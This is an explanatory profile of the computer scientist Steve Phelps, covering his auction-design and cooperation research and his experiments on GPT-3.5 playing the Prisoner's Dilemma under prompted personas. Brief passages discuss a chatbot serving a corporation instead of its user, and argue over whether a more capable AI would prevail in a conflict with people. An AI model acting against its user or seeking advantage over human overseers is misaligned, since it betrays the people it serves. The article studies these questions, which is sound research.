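# Steve Phelps: from computational economics to experiments with language models

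## Education, posts and the economic ideas behind his work

Steve Phelps is a UK-based computer scientist and software engineer who applies economic ideas to systems made up of many independent decision-makers. Between 2002 and 2016 he published mainly on simulated markets and the evolution of cooperation. In 2023, at University College London (UCL), he began running economic experiments on OpenAI's GPT models. These are large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to predict text. With the psychologist Yvan Russell he tested whether GPT-3.5 cooperates when a prompt gives it a cooperative or a selfish character. With Rebecca Ranson, also from a psychology department, he tested whether a GPT shopping assistant serves its customer or a corporation.

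His research question was always broader than markets. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, he posts as phelps-sg and describes his interest as "applying economics to AI safety". He wants to know whether and how systems of interacting agents stay stable when many of their members have an incentive "to disrupt the rest of the system" for their own gain. Phelps had already raised an early version of this question for software designers in his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* (2007). The designer of an online marketplace controls only the rules under which programs interact there, not how the programs behave, because other people wrote them.

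A similar difficulty arises when one company trains a chatbot that millions of strangers then use, and Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave this as their reason for drawing on economics in *Of Models and Tin Men*. They were responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared a conflict between people and a more capable AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess has two players with directly opposed interests, and both see the whole board. Most real dealings involve more parties, whose interests partly overlap and who each know things the others do not. This reply applies more to the analogy than to the fear behind it, since one player in a game with many players can still outplay all the rest. But it does explain why Phelps, who was trained on auctions, thought he could contribute.

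### Career

The fullest public summary of his career is *Steve Phelps*, an undated profile on The Org, a website that collects companies' organisation charts. Such a profile is weak evidence by itself, but papers and university pages support most of its academic entries. The exception is the first, a bachelor's degree in computing and artificial intelligence from the University of Sussex, for which The Org is the only source and gives no year.

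Phelps was at the University of Liverpool by 2002, when *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, a paper he wrote with Peter McBurney and others, gave his address as the university's Department of Computer Science. He submitted his thesis there in July 2007 under his full name, Stephen George Phelps. In it he thanked his supervisors, McBurney and Simon Parsons, and acknowledged funding from a British research council and a European Union programme. The university's repository record also gives 2007. A list of former doctoral students at King's College London, which names Parsons as joint supervisor, gives 2008, perhaps because that was when the degree was awarded.

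His next post was at the University of Essex, in the Centre for Computational Finance and Economic Agents. *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* (Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, 2010), a review article with the same main title as his thesis, gives the centre as his address. The *People* page of Essex's Computational Finance and Economics Research Laboratory, last updated in February 2012, lists him among the academic staff. *Economic drivers of biological complexity* (Phelps and Russell, 2015) still gives his Essex address. By 31 March 2016 he had moved to King's College London, his affiliation in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016). He therefore probably moved in 2015 or early 2016, though affiliations on papers can be out of date. Exactly when he started at Essex and when he left King's cannot be established, and The Org is the only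 source that specifies that both posts were lectureships.

The author index CSAuthors, in its entry *Steve Phelps*, lists 29 papers between 2002 and 2023, but none between 2016 and the two LLM studies of 2023. He may have published work in other fields in those years, which a computer science index can miss. Both LLM studies list a UCL computer science address in July 2023, as does a July 2024 version of the Russell study. The Org gives the post as honorary senior research associate. Universities commonly grant honorary titles to people who earn their living elsewhere, which would fit the rest of the profile, but no source says when he received this one.

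Outside his university posts, Phelps has worked mostly in software. CQF's *Dr Steve Phelps*, an undated biography from a finance-training programme, credits him with more than ten years of commercial software engineering. He co-founded Ripple Software, which made statistical tools for high-volume eBay sellers, and later Victria, which built a prototype dark pool, a private trading venue that keeps orders hidden until they execute. According to The Org, he also trains finance professionals for Fitch Learning and is co-founder and chief technology officer of mesonomics. His profile there gives his latest recorded position as senior software engineer at Cytora, which makes software for insurers. He does not appear in Cytora's organisation chart, so he may have left, or nobody may have added him. His latest affiliation with a firm date is the UCL address of July 2024.

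His two collaborators on the LLM work came to it from psychology. Middlesex University's *Dr Yvan Russell* page describes Russell as an hourly academic in the psychology department, with a doctorate from Liverpool in July 2007, the same month as Phelps's thesis. Russell's supervisor was Robin Dunbar, who argued that living in larger groups drove the growth of the human brain. Phelps opened his 2016 paper with that argument. Russell and Phelps had been writing together about cooperation among animals since at least 2013. Ranson was affiliated with the psychology department at Essex in 2023.

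### The concepts behind the experiments

Before 2023, Phelps's main tool was agent-based simulation. The programmer creates a population of software agents, gives each one a rule for making decisions, lets them interact, and records what happens to the population as a whole. The Bank of England's *Agent-based models* (2016) lists the method's names in different fields: individual-based models in biology, multi-agent systems in computer science, and agent-based computational economics in economics. The thesis gives the stock market as an example of what such a model should explain. Hundreds of thousands of traders follow whatever strategies they like, and nobody can predict the price of a single share. Yet the market as a whole still matches buyers with sellers fairly well, and it recovers after a crash without anyone directing it.

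Economists have traditionally modelled markets with equations, and to keep those solvable they often assume so many participants that no single one can move the price. This assumption fails in a wholesale electricity market with only a few generating companies, for example. A simulation doesn't need it, because it can model a few traders as well as thousands. Its weakness is that the results depend on the decision rules the programmer chose. Phelps says in his forum profile that he is particularly interested in whether models of learning and cooperation agree with empirical studies.

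Most economic models take the rules of a market as given and work out how people will behave. Mechanism design assumes that people will pursue their own interests and asks which rules would then produce a good outcome. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a selfish bidder who values the painting on sale at £100 has no reason to misstate that value by bidding more or less. If the best rival bid is £80, any bid above £80 wins, and the price is £80. If the best rival bid is £120, winning would mean paying £120 for a painting the bidder values at £100.

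Markets with many sellers as well as many buyers are harder to design. Phelps and colleagues name four things that designers typically want: goods go to the people who value them most, the market needs no outside subsidy, nobody loses by taking part, and nobody gains by lying about what a good is worth to them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, even with one buyer and one seller, no set of rules can guarantee all four in general. A designer therefore has to give something up, and theory that only establishes whether each goal is met is little help in deciding how much. Phelps's response was to improve the rules step by step while the participants' strategies adapt to them, an approach he named evolutionary mechanism design. He still uses the 1983 result, and cited it on LessWrong against a user who had treated efficiency as the essence of a market, adding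 that most real market mechanisms are not fully efficient.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is about the smallest system in which the members gain by disrupting the whole. Two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, used these payoffs, in dollars, with the first player's first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
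|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| First player defects | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player whose partner cooperates earns $7 by defecting and $5 by cooperating. A player whose partner defects earns $3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection therefore pays more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect earn $3 each, when they could have earned $5 each by cooperating. Any four payoffs in the same order (7 > 5 > 3 > 0) create the same dilemma. Phelps and Russell also required that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of what a defector and a cooperator earn when paired, here $10 against $7. Without that condition, players could do as well or better by taking turns to exploit each other.

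Repeating the game can make cooperation more profitable than defection. In the late twentieth century the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector collects $7 in the first round and $3 in each later round, while a constant cooperator collects $5 every round. Both have $10 after two rounds, but after three the defector has $13 and the cooperator has $15. Tit-for-tat is one form of conditional reciprocity, which means cooperating only with partners who cooperate. Much of Phelps's earlier work was about when such strategies survive.

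In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know the payoffs and are in the same position, but many conflicts are unequal. For example, a company may hire a salesperson who would prefer to work fewer hours, and it cannot easily see how hard the salesperson is trying. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent (the salesperson) acts on behalf of the principal (the company) but has different interests and knows something the principal does not, which is called information asymmetry. The company can either reward effort by paying a bonus for reaching a sales target or find ways to see more of what the salesperson does.

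Phelps used this idea long before he applied it to AI. In 2015, Phelps and Russell argued that many conflicts in nature take the same form, in which one organism exploits another that knows less. On LessWrong he has attributed the 2008 financial crisis to a principal-agent conflict between rating agencies and investment banks, which reduces a much-disputed history to a single cause. In his work with Ranson, the principal is the person using a chatbot and the agent is the model. It is debatable whether an LLM has interests of its own in the way a salesperson does, but Phelps and Ranson needed only the weaker claim that training can dispose it to choose differently from how its user would.

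That disposition comes from how developers build these models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To generate text, the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far it departs from the most likely choice. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so an experimenter has to run each trial many times.

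A model fresh from pre-training continues text in whatever way its training data makes likely, even if the result is false or offensive. Developers of the GPT-3.5 generation addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human labellers rated the model's answers, and the developers trained a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusted the first model towards answers that the second scored highly. This is one method of alignment, the effort to get an AI system's behaviour to match what people intend, but it leaves open which people. Phelps and Ranson noted that just 40 contractors produced the alignment data for GPT-3.5, and that no group of that size could represent the values of everyone who would later use the model. A user who disagrees with those contractors is therefore dealing with an agent that someone else has already instructed.

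A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without retraining. If the prompt opens by describing a ruthless trader or a selfless philanthropist, the model tends to answer in that character, which Phelps and his co-authors call a simulacrum. It is hard to predict how closely the character's choices will follow the description, because nobody wrote the model's decision rule the way Phelps wrote the rules for his simulated traders. He and Ranson compared this to the situation of psychologists, who run controlled experiments on behaviour because they cannot read a person's reasoning from the brain.

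## Research on auctions and the evolution of cooperation, to 2015

### Auctions whose traders learn

Phelps's Liverpool thesis is about double auctions, markets such as stock exchanges in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. Bidding in them is hard to predict because each trader's best offer depends on what the others do. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching alone. They have found equilibria only for particular versions of the double auction, starting in 1983 with one buyer and one seller.

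Phelps also complained that standard game theory does not show how traders would get from their present habits to an equilibrium. The London Stock Exchange is much older than game theory, and it can't replace its rules overnight whenever a theorist finds better ones. He thought such institutions had evolved gradually, with traders copying whatever seemed to work and exchanges amending their rules in response. A designer who wants to change a rule therefore needs to know whether traders who bid as they do now would learn to bid as the new rule requires.

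His first approach was a simulated arms race. In 2002 Phelps and colleagues evolved two populations side by side. One consisted of auction rules, which scored well if traders as a whole gained a lot. The other consisted of trading strategies, which scored well if the individual trader gained a lot. The strategies would presumably find ways to exploit the rules, and the researchers hoped that the rules would then adapt until they were hard to exploit. They concentrated on how the auctioneer sets the price after matching a buyer's bid with a seller's lower asking price. In one family of rules,

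price = k × bid + (1 − k) × ask

where the designer chooses k between 0 and 1. If the bid is £110 and the ask is £90, k = 0.5 gives a price of £100. With k = 1 the buyer pays the full bid. The seller's ask then has no effect on the price, so the seller gains nothing by inflating it, but the buyer has a reason to bid low. With k = 0 the positions are reversed. Phelps later conceded that the arms-race approach had several shortcomings. A general problem with such searches is that two populations can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium.

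Dave Cliff, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, was working on the same idea. In *Evolution of market mechanism through a continuous space of auction-types* (2002), first issued as a company report in 2001, he used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates from a set and makes altered copies of them. His candidates included the ordinary double auction, two one-sided auctions and a continuous range of hybrids between them. The hybrids regularly performed best. In a follow-up paper, he concluded that one-sided auctions had evolved in his first experiments only because he had held supply and demand fixed.

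According to Phelps, his group and Cliff were the first to apply evolutionary search to the design of double auctions. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Design of Online Auction Market Mechanisms*, Cliff used a single genetic algorithm to control both the market's rules and the traders' settings, so it searched for a combination that worked well together. Phelps instead gave the rules and the traders conflicting goals. This is closer to a real exchange, whose members do not adjust their behaviour for the good of the market.

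By 2007 he had replaced the arms race with a cycle that also uses observations of real traders. The designer starts with the existing rules and the strategies already in use, and then repeats four steps:

1. Search, by simulation, for new strategies that might displace the current ones.
2. Publish the results to the traders, observe which strategies they actually use and how often, and add any that the search missed.
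3. List the changes to the rules that are feasible.
4. Estimate how well each change would meet the design goals, given the strategies in use, and adopt the best.

Phelps saw publishing a profitable new strategy as a way for a market designer to intervene without changing the market's rules, since traders who adopt the strategy out of self-interest may move the whole market to a better equilibrium. He aimed for good designs without promising optimal ones.

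### How strategies spread

To estimate what traders will do under a proposed rule, Phelps used the replicator equation. It comes from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population according to how well they do against one another. For each strategy,

dx/dt = x(u − ū)

where x is the share of the population using the strategy and dx/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The strategy's average payoff against the current mix is u, and ū is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less declines. Because payoffs depend on the mix, a strategy can lose its advantage by becoming common.

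In the Hawk-Dove game, a standard example, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until one animal is injured and loses 4, while a Dove only displays and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the prize and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves earn 1 each.

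If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a Dove earns 1 − p. When 20% are Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8, so Hawks spread. When 80% are Hawks, a Hawk loses 0.4 while a Dove gains 0.2, so Hawks decline. The two earn the same, 0.5, when exactly half the population plays Hawk. Putting these payoffs into the replicator equation gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

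which is positive below one half and negative above it. Any population that starts with some of each therefore moves towards half Hawks. With other numbers the share of Hawks settles at the prize divided by the cost, provided the cost is larger. A population of Doves would earn 1 each, twice as much, but it could not last, because a lone Hawk among them would earn 2.

Phelps and Wooldridge (2013), in *Game Theory and Evolution*, introduced these ideas to readers of a journal on intelligent systems. Software agents have no genes, but the equation can still describe them, because copying can produce the same pattern of growth as breeding. Suppose each player occasionally compares earnings with a random other player and, if the other earns more, switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The chance that a Dove checks a Hawk's earnings is p(1 − p), and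 a Hawk earns 1 − 2p more than a Dove. Multiplying these gives the rate of change above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* also notes that "evolution" in such models can mean changes in beliefs and norms.

In Phelps's markets, the equation models managers who see a rival profiting from automated trading and install a similar program. It may not describe people who experiment or plan ahead, and it can never introduce a strategy that nobody uses, since x = 0 makes the rate of change zero. The cycle in the thesis therefore needs a separate search for new strategies, which Phelps, McBurney and Parsons developed further in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition* after Phelps moved to Essex.

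### Two ways to run an exchange

In *An evolutionary game-theoretic comparison of two double-auction market designs*, Phelps, Parsons and McBurney used the equation to compare the clearing house with the continuous double auction. In a clearing house, the auctioneer waits for everyone's offers and then matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, the auctioneer matches offers as they arrive. The New York Stock Exchange switched from clearing-house to continuous trading in the 1860s. Continuous trading handles large volumes better, but an early match can prevent a more valuable one.

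Suppose two buyers value a share at £100 and £60, and two sellers value theirs at £10 and £80. The largest possible gain is £90, when the £100 buyer trades with the £10 seller. If everyone quotes honestly and the £60 buyer and £10 seller arrive first, they trade for a gain of £50. The other two then trade for a gain of £20, making a total of £70, or 78% of the maximum. According to Phelps and his co-authors, honest quoting in a continuous double auction typically achieves about 80% of the possible gain, while real traders get close to 100% by quoting dishonestly. In the example, if the £10 seller holds out for £65, the £60 buyer won't pay that much and the £100 buyer gets the share.

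The researchers considered three strategies: honest quoting, a learning rule modelled on how people behave in experiments, and an automated trading program derived from one of Cliff's. Ten traders can choose among three strategies in 59,049 ways, but there are only 66 combinations if all that matters is how many traders use each strategy. For each combination, the researchers ran 2,000 simulated markets and recorded the average payoff to each strategy. They then applied the replicator equation to 1,000 random starting mixes to see where each would end. In nearly every case, one strategy took over completely.

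| Strategy that took over | Clearing house: share of cases | Clearing house: payoff | Continuous: share of cases | Continuous: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest quoting | 38% | 1.00 | 5% | 0.86 |
| Human-like learning | 11% | 0.99 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Automated program | 51% | 0.99 | 25% | 0.94 |

A payoff of 1.00 means that traders captured all the available gains. Weighting each payoff by how often its strategy took over gives the continuous auction an efficiency of 0.05 × 0.86 + 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.96. The same calculation gives the clearing house 0.99. The loss from continuous trading is much smaller than it would be if all traders quoted honestly, because they rarely settle on that strategy in the continuous auction. Phelps and colleagues concluded that this loss was acceptable in return for handling more trades. They found a similar gap, about three percentage points, with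 six traders.

These figures assume that every starting mix is equally likely. For an exchange with existing members, the researchers recommended weighting the starting mixes by what those members actually do. The figures also assume that traders have only three strategies, but a fourth could displace whichever one had taken over. In his 2010 review Phelps accepted this, but argued that an equilibrium among well-known strategies has some chance of lasting in the short term. That defence is fair for a slow-moving institution, but weaker for an online market where anyone can connect a new program. Computing time was also a constraint, since analysing one set of rules for ten traders took about 24 hours on the group's computer.

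### Simple traders and real prices

In the auction studies, the researchers varied the rules and let strategies adapt. In the finance work at Essex, they studied how much a market's behaviour depends on how clever its traders are. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that "zero-intelligence" programs, which quote largely at random, could capture most of the gains from trade in a double auction. This suggested that those gains were largely due to the auction's rules. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff replied that the prices such traders agree can settle far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. He introduced "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which also bid randomly but use a simple form of machine learning.

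Palit, Phelps and Ng (2012), in *Can a zero-intelligence plus model explain the stylized facts*, took up the idea of adding a little strategy to random traders. They tested for four stylized facts, which are statistical patterns that recur in real price data. Price changes do not follow a bell curve, and extreme changes are more common than a bell curve would predict (fat tails). Turbulent periods tend to follow turbulent ones (volatility clustering), and the statistical influence of past movements fades slowly (persistence). Random traders already reproduce some stylized facts but not all, and Palit and his co-authors expected the fit to improve as they gradually added strategic behaviour.

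It did not improve, which they took as support for the view that some patterns in financial markets come from more sophisticated learning and adaptation than their traders were capable of. In the same year, Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012) reported that markets made up entirely of random traders show roughly the right patterns but cannot match their magnitudes.

However, other simple additions might still work where the ones that Palit and his colleagues tried failed. A model with almost random traders could not produce long-lasting volatility until Hawley, LeBaron and colleagues (2024) added one very simple behaviour. The effect depended heavily on how supply and demand for immediate trades changed over time. The kind of strategy traders have may therefore matter more than how much strategy they have.

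### Trade without contracts

Human markets usually rely on someone to enforce agreements. Animals and plants have no courts, yet many of them exchange food, protection or other services. Phelps and Russell used economics in 2015 to explain how such exchanges survive cheating and how they create a benefit in the first place. They connected the two questions through a rule from the biologist Martin Nowak. Cooperation by direct reciprocity can evolve when

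w > c/b

where w is the probability that the same two individuals meet again, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the one who receives help. If grooming a partner costs 1 and is worth 2 to the partner, they must have a better than even chance of meeting again. If it is worth 5, a chance above one in five is enough. Anything that makes exchange more valuable therefore also makes cheating easier to contain.

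Specialisation is one source of value. Plants and certain soil fungi exchange carbon and phosphorus, and biologists have modelled this as trade. In an invented example, a plant can collect either 10 units of carbon or 5 of phosphorus in a day, and a fungus either 1 of carbon or 2 of phosphorus. The plant is better at both. But it gives up 2 units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus it collects, while the fungus gives up only half a unit, so the fungus has what economists call a comparative advantage in phosphorus. If they exchange the two elements one for one, both do better than by collecting everything themselves.

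A partner can still take its share and leave. Tit-for-tat is one possible answer, but Phelps and Russell acknowledged that field biologists rarely observe anything like it. They suggested that trust might grow through small, increasing exchanges. For example, two heroin dealers, who cannot sue each other, can divide the drugs and the money into small parcels and swap them one at a time, so that neither ever gains much by running off. The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt simulated a tournament of a Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation and found that a strategy called raise-the-stakes was evolutionarily stable. It starts with a small contribution and increases it if the partner responds well. Roberts and James Renwick later found in an experiment that people behaved similarly.

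The black hamlet, a fish that produces both eggs and sperm, may do something similar. Eggs are scarce and sperm is plentiful, so a fish gains most by fertilising a partner's eggs. Mating partners take turns offering a few eggs at a time. A fish that leaves early fertilises only one small batch and loses the chance to fertilise more.

Fruit works differently, because it contains both the seed and the sugar that rewards the animal for spreading it. An animal that stayed by the plant to eat around the seeds would be exposed to predators, so it is usually better off swallowing the fruit or carrying it away. Phelps and Russell called this a "secure payment system". The security is imperfect, since an animal can eat the sugar and destroy the seed by chewing it. Elsewhere in the paper, they noted that rodents eat seeds as well as dispersing them.

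Phelps and Russell also applied to animals the idea that a bid is believable because the bidder has to pay. A hungry babbler chick cries for food, but its siblings could cry just as loudly when full. Crying may also attract predators, and according to one theory, this risk makes crying worthwhile only for a chick that needs the food. The same reasoning led other biologists to propose that leks, gatherings where males display to visiting females, are in effect auctions for mates. Phelps and Russell found the proposal intriguing, but they said that nobody had proved any explanation of leks.

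The best evidence in the paper for the comparison with markets comes from baboons. Females groom mothers in return for time with their infants, and they give less grooming for this access when the group has more infants. Supply and demand would predict this, but simple reciprocity would not obviously do so. Phelps and Russell similarly predicted that fruit would contain more sugar per seed where fruit-eating animals are scarce. Even for the baboons, though, biologists can only measure grooming time. They cannot directly observe how much grooming reduces the groomer's chances of surviving and reproducing, or how much it improves the recipient's.

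The analogy is weaker for whole ecosystems. Phelps and Russell asked whether ecosystems could be "efficient" in the way economists say markets can be, and cited a model by the ecologist Zhibin Zhang in which competing species also help each other. The species in this model coexist more stably and have a larger total population than in the traditional model. But efficiency in the economist's sense depends on how much each participant values what it receives, not on total population. The gains from such partnerships also may not last. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), summarising earlier work in ecology, notes that apparently cooperative relationships between species can shift when incentives or conditions change.

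Comparisons with finance are even harder to justify. Phelps and Russell likened an animal's fat reserves to low-risk bonds and a varied diet to an investment portfolio. These analogies describe how one animal protects itself against risk, but shed little light on financial dealings between animals. *Finance as Extended Biology* (2025) argues that non-human animals rarely sustain the kinds of reciprocity that finance requires, such as keeping track of delayed returns or pooling risk.

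Phelps and Russell linked animal markets to Phelps's auction research through the idea that market rules can arise without a designer, as buyers, sellers and those who allocate goods adapt to one another. They did not claim that animal markets rival human ones. They borrowed a question from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who had asked whether human society is more like a house, built to an architect's plan, or a termite mound, which no termite has planned. Phelps and Russell thought the termite mound was a plausible comparison for both human and animal markets, but acknowledged that no evidence had settled the question.

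## Testing whether GPT-3.5 cooperates, 2023 to 2024

### The argument from games with shared losses

In 2015 Phelps and Russell argued that organisms with conflicting interests can still gain by dealing with one another. Phelps made a similar point about people and AI in May 2023, when he posted *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* on LessWrong to introduce a draft paper on how GPT-3.5 plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The post begins by criticizing the way people who worry about AI often compare it to a rival species. Phelps quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written that humans wiped out the West African black rhino because humans were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. Phelps thought the intuition behind such arguments came from chess and Go, where programs already outplay people. Those games are zero-sum: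 whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Many real conflicts are different because both sides can lose, as in a nuclear war. Phelps argued that the cleverer or more ruthless side need not win such conflicts. His example was Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and neither wants to be the one who swerves. If one driver removes the steering wheel and the other sees this, the second driver's best response is to swerve. The first driver wins by giving up the option to swerve, which takes no great intelligence. Cold War strategists reasoned the same way when they put retaliation on automatic alert to make the threat believable.

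A critic could answer that a much more capable system may not need to bargain at all. Chicken is another name for the Hawk-Dove game, and in the earlier example of that game the prize was worth 2 and an injury subtracted 4. With those figures, fighting a committed Hawk yields −1 on average and retreating yields 0, so retreating is better. But if one side is so well protected that an injury subtracts only 1, fighting yields it (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and it has no reason to give way, whatever the other side commits to. The rhinos faced roughly this kind of opponent, since they had very little to threaten humans with. A capable system might also be quicker to commit to not giving way.

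Phelps's argument shows that skill at chess doesn't determine who would come out ahead when both sides can be hurt, but not that people would keep enough leverage over a far more capable AI for this to matter. Phelps claimed only that the cleverest or most ruthless agents "do not necessarily prevail".

If two players know that the sixth round of a Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no reason to earn goodwill in the fifth round, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate in such games anyway, usually on condition that their partner does too. Phelps attributed this to social norms and wanted to know whether language models had picked them up from human text. Developers could already turn a model into an autonomous agent simply by giving it a persona and a goal, but as far as Phelps knew, researchers had done little to test how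 real AI systems behave in cooperative tasks.

In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in GPT models* (2023), Phelps asked forum users to check 19 draft questions for OpenAI's evals, a public collection of benchmarks that had tests for chess but, as far as he could tell, none for simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some questions asked for the best move in that game or in a disguised rock-paper-scissors, and others asked the model to work out a player's strategy from past moves. Six of the 19 answers in his key are wrong (three problems, each in two wordings). In one problem, 0 beats 1, 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 0, and the opponent picks 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, choosing 1 earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, choosing 2 earns 0 and choosing 0 loses 0.4. The best reply is always to choose 1, but the key gave a mix of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2,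 which earns only 0.16. In the second problem, the opponent splits evenly between 0 and 1, and the key recommended 1, which can only draw or lose. The best reply is 0, which draws or wins. In the third, the key had a conditional cooperator cooperate straight after its partner defected. A model that reasoned correctly would have lost marks on these drafts, but Phelps had asked for corrections and planned to submit the questions on 1 June, so the mistakes may not have survived.

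### Characters in an investment game

Phelps and Russell posted the first version of their study online in May 2023 and a heavily revised one in mid-2024. The revised version uses 15 short character descriptions in five groups. The altruistic group includes a "selfless philanthropist", and the competitive group includes a "ruthless equities trader". The control group has one blank description and two neutral ones, "a helpful assistant" and a participant in a psychology experiment.

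After the description, a script told the model that it would make investment choices with a partner waiting in the next room. In each of six rounds, both would choose between two projects, such as "green" and "blue", with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. The partner was actually a short program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation in one condition and defection in another. In a separate Dictator Game, the character decided how much money to give a partner who had to accept the decision.

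Small changes in wording, even a switch to capital letters, can affect a model's answer, so the researchers varied the project names, the order of the choices, the partner's pronoun, the capitalisation and whether the model had to explain its answer. They drew 30 random combinations for each description and called each one a participant, which made 450. Every participant played each of the four partners three times for every combination of three GPT-3.5 releases and two temperatures, giving 72 games per participant and 32,400 in total. The model refused to play or gave an invalid answer in about a tenth of them, leaving 29,146 Prisoner's Dilemma games to analyse.

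The averages below give the share of rounds in which the character cooperated, or the share of the money that it gave away.

| Group | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The descriptions clearly affected behaviour. The effect was clearer in the Dictator Game, where selfish and competitive characters nearly always gave nothing. Individual games of the Prisoner's Dilemma varied widely, with a standard deviation within each group of between 0.37 and 0.39, which is larger than the gap between the most and least cooperative groups.

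Missing games could not have produced the main contrast, but they make the smaller differences less certain. About 14% of the competitive group's games and 10% of the selfish group's are missing. Depending on how the model would have played them, the competitive average could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43 and the selfish average anywhere from 0.37 to 0.47, and those ranges overlap. The cooperative group is missing only 4% of its games, so its average could not have been below 0.59.

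### Which predictions held

Phelps and Russell tested ten hypotheses and found clear support for three. Cooperative characters cooperated more than selfish or competitive ones. Cooperation was higher in the repeated game than in the one-shot game. Cooperative characters also cooperated more with a partner who opened by cooperating than with a tit-for-tat partner who opened by defecting.

Four more hypotheses held in part. For example, altruists cooperated most in the repeated game, but in the Dictator Game they did not give significantly more than cooperative characters. The researchers had expected the control group to differ from all the others, but it behaved much like the cooperative group in the repeated game. They suggested that conditional reciprocity may be the default behaviour of GPT models. The Dictator Game results limit that idea, because the control group gave less than half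 as much as the cooperative group when the partner could not return the favour.

How strongly GPT-3.5 responded to its partner varied a good deal between releases. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) were with a tit-for-tat partner who opened by cooperating than with a partner who always defected. If the odds were 6.8 times higher, for example, a character that cooperated half the time with the constant defector would cooperate 87% of the time with the tit-for-tat partner.

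| Group | March 2023 release | June 2023 release | November 2023 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Control | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Selfish | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Phelps and Russell had predicted that altruists would cooperate whatever their partner did. The November release came closest to this, with altruists cooperating at least 75% of the time with every partner. In the 2024 version they credited this to further training on human feedback, though they had no control over what OpenAI changed between releases. The figures don't show steady progress, since the June altruists' cooperation depended far more on their partner than the March altruists' did.

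The cooperative characters reciprocated, but they did not play tit-for-tat. A strict tit-for-tat player cooperates in only one round of six against a constant defector, but in three against another tit-for-tat player who opens with a defection, because the two take turns cooperating. GPT-3.5's cooperative characters showed no significant difference in cooperation between these two partners. Three hypotheses were rejected, one of them because of this result. Another was that all three releases would behave alike.

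The last rejected hypothesis was that selfish characters would hardly cooperate. Phelps and Russell expected competitive characters to cooperate slightly more than selfish ones, but the selfish ones cooperated more. The payoffs fit the result better than the prediction. Against a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating, a player who always defects earns 7 + 5 × 3 = $22 over six rounds, while one who cooperates five times and then defects earns 5 × 5 + 7 = $32. A player who only wants money therefore has good reason to cooperate with such a partner, but one who only wants to beat the partner does not, because both plans finish $7 ahead.

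Oddly, this is something like the paper's own informal predictions, in which selfish characters sometimes cooperated to win a partner's trust and then exploit it, and competitive characters behaved much like constant defectors. The June release showed a hint of such calculation, as its selfish characters' odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times higher with a tit-for-tat partner than with one who always cooperated and was therefore safe to exploit. The other two releases showed no significant difference between those partners, and an average over six rounds cannot show whether any character was waiting until the end to defect.

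### What changed after the first version

The May 2023 version had the same title as the LessWrong post and presented the experiment as a contribution to AI alignment. By 2024 the title was *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, and the paper aimed to study chatbots the way psychologists study people. It attributes the motives to the simulacrum, the character the model plays, rather than to the model itself. On this view GPT-3.5 has no character of its own to measure, because even the helpful assistant that users meet usually comes from hidden instructions.

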